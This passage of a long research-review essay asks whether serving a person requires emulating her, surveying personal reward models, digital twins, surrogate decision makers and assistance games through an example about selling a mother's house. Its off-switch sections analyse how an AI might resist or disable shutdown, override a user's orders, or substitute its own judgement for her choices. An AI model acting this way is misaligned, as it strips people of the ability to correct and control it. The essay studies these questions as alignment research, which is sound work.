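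This matters for Wyeth's claim that a person's values are about as complex as her mind. K(Ana's values), the length of the shortest program for them, may well be enormous. But an AI trained on data from millions of people already knows some of what Ana wants. She wants her letter to the roofer to be accurate, to give the right address and not to insult him, as nearly anyone would. The amount the AI still has to learn about her is closer to K(Ana's values | people in general), which could be far smaller.

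How much smaller is unknown. Fifteen bits took the volunteers' system to 67%, but that result doesn't show how many it would need for 99%. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations on PRISM, the benefit of adding features levelled off at about six. This may be because they allowed only 40 answers per user, and each added feature takes more answers to estimate, rather than because tastes in chatbot replies are simple.

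### Nineteen values

Ana's decision about the house depends much more on her values than on her taste in prose. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) describe people directly by their values. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, including tradition, security and achievement. A person rates how much she resembles the people described in 57 short statements, and the researchers reduce her ratings to 19 numbers, one for each value, measured relative to her average rating.

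Their system then uses a language model to rate how relevant each value is to a given question, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplies each rating by the person's score for that value. Suppose Ana scores 1.2 on tradition, 0.4 on security and −0.6 on achievement, and the model rates their relevance to a question about the house as 1, 0.5 and 1. The products are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.6, so the AI would stress tradition and security in its advice and play down achievement.

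Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, using invented dilemmas that set values against each other. Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The table shows how well the ranking of values from these ratings matched the person's own, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| What the model had to go on | Rank correlation |
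|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
| The two most relevant values, plus any to play down | 0.372 |
| The same, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 |

Demographic facts were almost useless. More surprisingly, the model did better with a few relevant values than with the whole profile. Knowing more about someone doesn't help much if the AI can't identify which parts matter now. The model also served some people less well, especially those who care most about power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that such values conflict with the cautious, considerate manner that chatbots learn in training.

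The effect was less noticeable to human readers. On a six-point scale, they rated the targeted values only 0.19 points more prominent in replies that used the selected values than in ordinary ones. The study measured whether a reply reflected a person's priorities and didn't try to predict her decisions. For example, an AI could write movingly to Ana about tradition and still recommend the wrong buyer.

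### From replies to decisions

A personal reward model can only weigh the features it has. If none of them distinguishes the family from the developer, the difference in features is zero and the formula gives σ(0), or 50%, whatever Ana's weights are and however many more answers she gives. The model might learn a feature for loyalty if loyalty mattered in enough other people's comparisons, but it wouldn't learn one for her mother's roses.

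Good features can, however, help a system go beyond the options it learned from. Thonet and colleagues tested their system on ten fantasy characters who had to choose what to do in a game. One of them, an aggressive half-orc barbarian called Grog, had been choosing among actions that were mostly too polite for him. The system learned what his choices had in common and proposed new actions, which a language model rated 3.30 out of 5 for fit, compared with 2.87 for the best action he had been offered. An AI would need to take a similar step to find Ana a third buyer. But a language model also generated Grog's preferences, and the test didn't involve anyone who was grieving.

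Reward models do worse on tests designed to expose their weaknesses. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could choose replies to suit users with different preferences, and the best model succeeded 49.27% of the time. Larger models don't reliably do better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter reward model scored lower than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas.

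Personalising replies from real conversations is also difficult. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had language models extract facts about people from their past chats, then use the relevant ones in new replies. The models often inferred too much from a single remark. One inferred that a user was learning French because he had asked for one translation, and another attributed an invented job applicant's five years of marketing experience to the user. Human annotators rated about 20% of the extracted facts as relevant to a new request, while the models rated 40 to 60% as relevant. Even when the models used only facts the annotators considered relevant, they judged 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than generic ones.

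Language models rated the same replies more highly than the annotators did, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such judges. But the annotators weren't the users, and might have missed what a user would have liked. That could partly explain why Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers, who judged replies written for them, were more satisfied.

### The value or the handwriting

Suppose Ana has hired five tradesmen since her mother's funeral, each time choosing someone who had known her mother over a stranger. By coincidence, the ones who had known her mother all sent handwritten quotes, and the strangers all sent emails. Now she must choose between a friend of her mother's who emailed a quote and a stranger who sent a handwritten one. An AI that understands why she chose the others will pick the friend, but one that has only noticed the handwriting will pick the stranger.

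*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built on this pattern. It pairs 11 moral and social values, such as justice, tradition and not doing harm, with 20 superficial preferences, such as formal or informal address. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, in which a value and a superficial preference always go together. It then predicts the user's choice between one option that fits the value and another that fits the superficial preference. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

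The nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 0.30, and every one scored below chance. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because they focused on the surface features when reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Results varied by value, with tradition reaching 0.51.

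This is worrying for anyone who hopes an AI will learn Ana's values from her habits, though the test is harder than ordinary life, where a value and a surface preference seldom coincide every time. In the test's examples they always coincide, so both explanations fit the evidence equally well, and a user might really care about formality. The models go wrong by guessing poorly which kind of reason people usually have. Guessing better requires general knowledge about people, which they couldn't get from more examples of the same user with the same coincidence.

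The failure also has a fairly narrow cause, which is that the language models could recognise a value in an option but struggled to infer one from a pattern of choices. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told human participants which value a user held, the participants picked the matching option 91% of the time. The models were also highly accurate when told which values the options expressed. Newer models, or models trained for the task, may do better.

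### Do a few weights count against emulation?

Ruling out a detailed model of somebody in a large network is usually hard. Personal reward models are an exception, because they store everything they learn about a new user in a handful of weights, which can't hold an emulation of her. The shared network may contain a great deal of information about people, but it would treat any two users with the same weights identically. The volunteers' 67% therefore shows that an AI with very little information about a particular person can still serve her better than a generic one does.

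Wyeth could accept this without giving up weak necessity, his claim that alignment in practice requires an emulation. He is concerned with an agent that acts for someone across her whole life and is nearly always right. The volunteers still preferred the ordinary reply a third of the time. Being wrong that often is harmless when the result is a slightly stiff paragraph, but not when an agent is deciding whether to sell Ana's house, because she can't undo the sale.

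The failures don't establish his claim either. An AI that can't tell whether Ana cares about handwriting or about her mother's friends could ask her, and one sentence from her would settle it. It lacks a single fact, which is much less than a copy of her mind. But an AI that runs her affairs for years would need many such facts, and it would have to notice each time it was missing one.

A better test would follow real people through unfamiliar decisions, give the AI more and more weights for each person, and record how often it made mistakes. If the errors nearly vanished after a few hundred weights, that would count strongly against Wyeth's claim. If they kept falling without levelling off as the model of the person grew, that would be the first direct evidence for it. The experiments so far stop at a few dozen answers per person, and almost all of them are about which paragraph someone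 would rather read.

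## How well do today's models of individuals predict those individuals?

The personal reward models in the previous section learned from a few dozen answers about which reply someone liked. Other researchers have built *digital twins*, which are language models given hours of material about a person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The best twins predict people's survey answers nearly as well as people repeat their own answers when asked again, but twins have done much worse at predicting what people do with money or in unfamiliar situations.

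### Two hours with an interviewer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life story and views on society and followed up on their answers. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

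In a version from November 2026, the researchers rebuilt the twins with the language model Claude Opus 5.5. For each question, they gave Claude what they had on a person except her answer to that question, and asked it to answer as she would. They dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often the predictions exactly matched people's first answers to the remaining 150.

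| Source of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey together | 72.8% |
| A model that also trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The result for demographics is only slightly better than the row above, which shows how a program would have done if it knew nothing about anyone and always gave the most popular answer. The interview and survey together improved on that program by 13.5 percentage points, which is the best measure of how much information about the individual improved the twins' predictions.

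The 75.2% came from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. When they fine-tuned it with only demographics, it reached just 62.2%, so it still needed detailed information about each person. But this kind of training works only for questions that many other people have answered. Developers can ask 800 people about gun laws but not about whether to sell Ana's mother's house, so 72.8% is the more relevant figure for her.

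The twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes. Participants had directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, they had said something that pointed to the answer, such as that they were a full-time student, who probably has no supervisor at work. As with personal reward models, much of the necessary knowledge was about people in general.

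### What the retest measures

It is tempting to treat 79.5% as the most that any model could achieve, but a predictor can agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. Suppose that whenever someone asks Ana a certain question, she has an 80% chance of saying yes. If her two answers are independent, they match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68,

whereas a predictor that always says yes is right 80% of the time. Test-retest agreement shows how much people waver, which makes it a useful yardstick but not a strict limit. It may also be somewhat high in this study, because Park and colleagues suspect that some participants remembered their first answers.

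The twins were wrong about more than a quarter of the answers. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which here gives 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. That figure is easy to misread as the share of answers the twins got right.

Some of those errors would do little harm, since a person who wavers between two answers may not mind which one her AI chooses. But wavering can't explain all of them, because participants changed only 20.5% of their answers and the twins got 27.2% wrong. Even if the twins got every changed answer wrong, their remaining errors, 6.7% of all answers or about one in fifteen, were on questions that the person answered the same way both times. The true share of such errors could be much higher.

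For the twins of 200 participants, the researchers asked Claude how likely each possible answer was. Its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. This could help Ana more than another point or two of accuracy, because the AI can wait and ask her when its best guess has a low probability.

### Playing for money

The twins did worst in the five games. In one, a participant divides money with a stranger. In another, she decides how much to send to someone who may not return a fair share. Participants could earn up to $10 extra, depending on what they and others chose. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between each person's choices and the predicted ones.

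| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| The average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Interview and survey together | 0.29 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 0.21 |

Two hours of interview and a long survey did not improve the predictions here. The twins tended to do what Claude does by default. With no information about anyone, Claude sent half its money in the trust game. The twins also sent about half, but real participants sent 68%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, mainly by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

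Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they behave when money or reputation is involved. Ana might sincerely tell an interviewer that money means little to her, then find it hard to turn down the developer's extra 30,000. People also change their own choices in these games. In a group of 200 participants, only 53% of choices were the same two weeks later. But participants' earlier choices still predicted their later ones better than the twins did, so people have some stable habits that the twins missed.

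### The Columbia twins

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, published in *Science Advances*. They made a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies, whose plans they had registered in advance, on both the people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job.

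Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The study also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who gave higher answers.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
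|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, without the model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. There was probably room for improvement. An earlier version of the paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compared the twins' score with the 0.817 that people from the same panel had achieved when repeating their own answers, although the tasks were different.

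The twins were also too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without personal information than to the real person's. The twins that Park's team built from interviews and surveys did better in this respect. Their answers matched the person's on 73% of survey questions and matched the answers Claude gave without personal information on 64%.

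### Right order, wrong answer

In the Columbia results, personal data improved correlation more than accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of a question about how much people felt they lacked control. Using the full set of answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The paper gives a simple example of how more information can help digital twins rank people correctly without making their individual answers more accurate. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that have only demographic information answer 3 for both, so each is one point off. Twins with full information answer 3 and 5, which correctly shows which person feels less in control, but each is still one point off.

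A company deciding which customers to call first may only need to rank them correctly, but an AI acting for one person usually needs an accurate estimate of how much that person values something. Suppose saving the house from demolition is worth 60,000 to Ana and 40,000 to her brother, but their twins estimate 25,000 and 5,000. The twins correctly predict that Ana cares more. But the developer's offer is 30,000 higher than the family's, so an AI relying on Ana's twin would wrongly sell to the developer.

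### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. The 72.8% and the 0.748 aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only exact matches and the second gives credit for coming close. The correlations are also calculated differently. For personality, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for twins with both kinds of data, calculated across each person's five traits. The Columbia team calculated its correlations across people, one outcome at a time.

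The Park twins look less accurate when correlations are calculated across people. For interview-based twins, the correlation on personality traits is 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people repeat the test. On the games, the twins' correlation is 0.11, which is below the Columbia average, compared with 0.44 when people repeat the games. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same pattern with several other models. On a set of reasoning and decision tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, while correlations within each person's set of answers were much higher.

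The kind of task probably matters more than the measure. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested the twins on 183 questions held back from the same panel. They scored the twins much as the Columbia team did, yet their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation across people was 0.59. Questions from one survey tend to resemble each other, so the twins already had answers to similar ones. The Columbia team deliberately included new and unpublished tasks, which are more like deciding whether to sell a mother's house.

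The Columbia team also checked whether the data or the language model limited the predictions. They trained a conventional statistical model to predict each outcome from the same 500 answers, using up to 650 people's real responses. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers apparently lacked much of what determined people's responses, at least in a form either method could use.

Newer language models have helped with some tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park's combined twins on the General Social Survey from 68.3% to 72.8%, but did not consistently improve their results in the games. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, and their best correlation in any version was 0.232. A current model might do better on their tasks. After collecting their data, Park and two of his colleagues founded Simile, a company that develops simulations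 of people.

More data doesn't always help much. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the panel's questions by how informative they were and found diminishing returns once a twin had the top three-quarters. Zhang and Ma predicted personality nearly as well from the most relevant facts about a person as from all the facts they had. A predictor can therefore do well on familiar subjects with a modest amount of the right information, but these studies don't show how much it would need for unfamiliar ones.

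### Relatives at the bedside

Doctors have long relied on people to predict what a patient would want. Suppose Ana falls on her hike and arrives at a hospital unconscious. The doctors ask her brother which treatments she would choose, a practice known as *substituted judgment*. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients about hypothetical treatments and asked their relatives or other chosen representatives to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

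A twin with 72.8% accuracy doesn't necessarily understand Ana better than her brother does. The score depends heavily on how many answers are possible and how much people agree about them, and nobody asked the relatives to predict answers to the General Social Survey. A fair comparison would have relatives and twins predict the same people's answers to the same medical questions. The review does show that doctors accept a high error rate when someone has to decide for a patient who can't speak for herself. Ana might also want her brother to decide for reasons unrelated to his accuracy.

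In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues propose predicting a patient's wishes in such cases with a language model fine-tuned on material specific to her, such as her past treatment decisions. Earlier proposals would have predicted her wishes from those of demographically similar people. Critics objected that even accurate predictions of this kind fail to respect her autonomy, because the evidence is not about her own values or reasons.

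The results from Park's team support this preference for personal data, at least for attitudes. The Columbia results are a reason for caution, because the benefit nearly disappeared on new tasks, and deciding whether to stay on a ventilator is new to most people. Ana's emails might show that she hates hospitals but not whether she would tolerate one to live another five years.

### A person in a prompt

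Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and existential risk, has tried to model a person from documents, a method he calls "sideloading". The builder writes a long prompt, perhaps the length of a book, with facts about the person, her memories and samples of how she talks. A language model then answers in character, and the person corrects its answers and adds whatever was missing.

The corrections are the most promising part. If one of the model's answers implied that Ana rarely thinks about her mother's house, she could add her Sunday visits to the prompt, which no questionnaire had asked about. But someone chatting with her own double may be easily impressed by its voice. Like the language model trained on a diary, a sideload could invent a missing memory in exactly the right style. A better test would be whether the model predicts real decisions of Ana's that were left out of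 the prompt. She would also have to keep updating the prompt, because a fixed description doesn't learn as she does. Byrnes raised the same objection to imitation.

### From answers to decisions

An AI that acts for Ana needs more than good predictions of what she would say. Tests like these count every question equally, so a mistake about a television habit lowers a twin's score as much as a mistake about her religion. They also give a twin credit for reproducing her errors.

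Twins often fail to reproduce people's errors anyway. Zhang and Ma used a task in which people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their guesses towards it. Twins based on the model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. This predicts people poorly, but Ana probably wouldn't mind an assistant that knew more geography than she did. In another task, about whether to accept a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did in the five models with reported figures. This difference matters more, because a person may stand by their refusal. If Ana refused and an AI quietly substituted the sensible answer, it would be acting on its own judgement while presenting it as hers.

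The AI also has to consider what happens if its prediction is wrong. Suppose Ana's twin is 73% sure that she would accept the family's offer. Selling the house against her wishes would cost her 100 units of regret, and letting a welcome offer lapse would cost her 20. The expected losses are

selling: 0.27 × 100 = 27
waiting: 0.73 × 20 = 14.6

The AI should therefore wait, even though it thinks she would probably sell. It should sell only if it is more than about 83% sure she would. If she would regret a wrongful sale and a missed one equally, the threshold would be 50%. To set the threshold, the AI has to know how much each mistake would hurt her, and the Columbia twins were often wrong about amounts even when they ranked people correctly.

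## Can deference, wider options or social roles replace knowledge of the person?

If an AI is only 73% sure that Ana would sell her mother's house, and a wrongful sale would hurt her much more than a missed one, it should wait for her. Some researchers want an AI to serve people mainly through this kind of restraint, even when its predictions are strong. The AI could defer to Ana's decisions, try to leave her as many options as possible, or follow the standards people would expect of a human in the same job. All three require much less knowledge of her than an emulation would contain, but more than they first appear to.

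### Asking before acting

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act in the same world and earn the same reward,

reward = R(s, a, b; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the person does, *b* is what the AI does and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The AI has to earn as much reward as it can anyway, so it must treat her behaviour as evidence about θ.

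Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small game of this kind to work out when an AI would let a person stop it. Suppose Ana is back from the mountains and her AI could hire a firm to clear the boxes out of her mother's house. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that this would be a relief, worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that it would break her heart, worth −20. It has three options:

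- clear the boxes without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- drop the idea: 0
- tell Ana the plan and let her stop it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is best because Ana knows which case is true. The AI needs good reason to think that her answer depends on what clearing the boxes would mean to her, but it doesn't need a theory of her grief. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth −1, and the AI would do better to drop the idea.

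Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the AI never does worse on average by deferring to her. It does better whenever it thinks the action might help her but might also harm her, even if it is very confident, though the gain may be tiny. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an AI that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The expected value is 40 if it books the hotel outright and 40.5 if it asks first.

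### When the AI knows the answer

The better the AI knows Ana, the less it gains by asking her. The table shows how the values in the boxes example change as the AI becomes surer that clearing the boxes would help. The last column assumes that Ana gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps because she is tired.

| AI's confidence | Clear without asking | Ask, if Ana never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in ten |
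|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If Ana never makes mistakes, the benefit of asking her shrinks to nothing as the AI becomes more sure of what she wants, but asking never does harm. If she sometimes does make mistakes, an AI that is more than about 95% sure does better by going ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that is certain what someone wants has reason to defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

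They also derive a formula for the gain from deferring when the AI's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to the value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the AI's best guess)

As the AI learns about Ana, σ² falls and the first term shrinks. Her mistakes keep the second term from disappearing, so the gain eventually becomes a loss. Designers could make the AI less certain than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful to her. In the researchers' simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

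### Fully updated deference

Even an AI that is uncertain about what people want may have an alternative to obeying them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that avoids being switched off, learns everything it can about what people want, and then acts on its own conclusions. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this argument as a reply by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, to CHAI, the research centre of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

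Suppose Ana's AI could learn for certain how she feels about the boxes by watching her for two weeks. Watching first and then deciding alone would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as asking an infallible Ana and more than the 4.6 from asking a fallible one. If the fallible Ana tried to switch the AI off today, it would therefore have a reason to resist, because it expects to know better in two weeks. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about her. They acknowledge that other sources might lead an AI to disable its switch first and learn afterwards.

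If the AI reaches the right answer, Ana loses control but gets what she wants. The argument is more worrying if the AI's method of learning leads it to a wrong answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to learn which colour people prefer but none to reconsider the paperclips. Similarly, an AI that is unsure only about Ana's price might treat "I don't want to sell" as a very high price.

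One possible fix is to make the AI believe it can't learn what people want by watching them. Arbital argues that this undermines the reason for deferring to them, which is that their behaviour depends on what they want and is therefore evidence of it.

A defender of assistance games could reply that the problem is the AI's starting assumptions, and that with good ones the AI would converge on what Ana wants. According to Arbital, this would solve the problem, and a rule for learning someone's values could be much simpler than a full description of them. The idea of a pointer rests on the same hope. But people want an off switch because they aren't sure they have chosen the right starting assumptions, and the switch is least reliable when those assumptions are wrong.

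This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to both model Ana in detail and defer to her, because a complete model removes this reason to defer. Wyeth accepts this because he thinks a finished copy wouldn't need to be corrigible. The AI would still have another reason to defer if Ana cares about making her own decisions. Suppose she loses 2 points when the AI acts without asking. Even an AI that was certain about the boxes would then get 8 by going ahead and 9 by asking, if Ana errs one time in ten. It would keep asking unless she erred more than one time in five. For this to work, the AI has to know how much she minds, or its designers have to build in respect for her authority that doesn't depend on such estimates.

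### Ignorance doesn't guarantee obedience

An AI that knows less about Ana won't necessarily listen to her more readily. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied robots that use a person's orders as evidence about her preferences and then do what seems best for her. In the simulations, the robots chose among ten actions with ten features. They did obey less as they learned, until they followed only the orders that really were best for the person. They served her better than a robot that obeyed every order, because she sometimes gave bad ones.

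The results changed when a robot's model left out features that mattered to the person. It then obeyed *less* than it should have, and sometimes a blindly obedient robot would have served her better. Adding irrelevant features made a robot obey more. Suppose Ana has three offers for the house:

| Buyer | Price | Time to complete the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord | 360,000 | 6 weeks |
| A family | 390,000 | 4 weeks |
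| A developer | 420,000 | 2 weeks |

Ana tells her AI to accept the family's offer. If the AI scores offers by adding up weighted terms for price and speed, no choice of weights makes the family's offer the single best one, because it lies exactly halfway between the others. The AI can then only interpret her order as a mistake. If it also had a term for what happens to the house, it could interpret the order as a sign of what she values. So an AI continues to defer to Ana if it considers many things that might matter to her, but defers less as it grows confident about how much each one matters. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of obedience by including more features than seem necessary.

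An AI that is confident in a false model of a person can be worse than one that knows it lacks a model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that an AI with mistaken assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game.

Neth adds two reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. It might not value learning, for example because it gives extra weight to the worst case and so avoids evidence that could mislead it. It might also mishear the person's answer. In his hotel example, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking without asking, so the AI would stop asking if it misheard a little over 1% of replies.

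*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them has information the other lacks. Suppose Ana's AI has read the surveyor's report on the roof and she hasn't. It might expect her to reject a repair that she would approve if she had read it too. The paper also finds that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI *less* inclined to defer, so showing Ana the report might not help.

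### A helper that watches you build

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. The person has a plan for one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and the assistant can't see the plan. Both can place and break blocks, and they each earn a point for every correct change and lose one for every wrong change.

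A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict which block belonged in each position and what the person would do next. The assistant then used those predictions to look ahead and compare possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

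Training the assistant required a simulated person, and the quality of the simulation mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several ways of imitating them.

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real moves (lower is better) | Share of the house finished alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pure planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Pure imitator | 1.89 | 41% |
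| Imitator that also plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planner built far too efficiently to resemble a person. The imitator predicted individual moves well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The imitator with planning added was the most realistic builder overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper built only about 3%. Real participants then built the same house repeatedly, with and without help. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With the new assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They particularly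 liked how it responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke the other misplaced ones.

The assistant did this knowing nothing about a participant except what she did in the game. Picking one house out of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely ones would take about 1,330 yes-or-no answers, but the assistant already knew what houses usually look like, and the participant supplied the rest as she built. It could dig a foundation without knowing much about her plan, but it needed specific information to add the final decorations. This counts against the idea that useful help requires a detailed model of the individual, but also against the idea that deference needs no model at all, since the assistant relied on a fairly realistic model of how people in general build.

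The game is much easier than Ana's problem in one respect, because every participant had a finished plan that showed where each block belonged. Ana has no plan for her mother's house, and she can't show the AI what she wants by starting to sell it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. Wyeth would expect an assistance game that worked extremely well to end in something like an emulation, but this assistant would not come close to testing that prediction.

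### Can a rough understanding be enough?

Christiano thinks that an AI can be corrigible with only a rough understanding of the person it serves. He argues that an AI that acts on Ana's present wishes will be corrigible if she wants to stay in charge of it. It needn't know how she feels about her mother's roses to know that she doesn't want it to lie to her or forge her signature. He also expects a mostly corrigible AI to help her find and fix its faults, and so become more corrigible. Developers could therefore start with a slightly flawed AI and still end up with an acceptable one.

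He distinguishes this from acting on someone's long-term values. An AI that effectively pursued Ana's long-term values might temporarily take control away from her to keep her safe or to get things done faster. An AI trained to imitate a person who simply goes after what she wants wouldn't be corrigible either, so even a perfect emulation of Ana might not be.

A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, objected that the AI still has to learn to model its user, Ana, and that it starts from a "brain" very unlike hers, without the head start that her friends have. It might therefore need superhuman speed or intelligence to understand her as well as an ordinary human assistant would. Until then, it would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a person would. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that determine how dangerous an assistant is. He also doubted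 that a human-level AI would necessarily be worse than people at modelling other people.

Language models have weakened this objection since then. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they begin with a good deal of knowledge about grief, houses and brothers. They still predict individuals poorly in unfamiliar situations, but corrigibility mostly requires general knowledge of this kind.

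A harder problem is that the AI has to recognise which decisions to ask about. Christiano raised the case of an AI that doesn't notice that a choice is morally important, sees no value in asking and decides wrongly. When the commenter asked whether this would violate alignment, he said it wouldn't, because by his definition the AI would have made a moral error while still trying to do what the person wants. Ana's AI, for example, might see heating an empty house as waste and cancel the contract to save her money. It wouldn't have defied her, because it didn't realise there was anything to ask. It could check with her about everything, but then she might gain little from delegating to it. Deference works best if the AI has at least a rough idea of what she would want to decide for herself.

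Corrigibility may not emerge as easily as Christiano hopes. According to *The Veto Variable*, developers could plausibly train a stable disposition to defer by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Other researchers doubt that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences would be enough to make it corrigible, and would rather make corrigibility an explicit goal.

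### Leaving her more options

An AI could also help Ana without finding out what she wants, by making it easier for her to get whatever that turns out to be. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition,

E(s) = max I(A; S | s),

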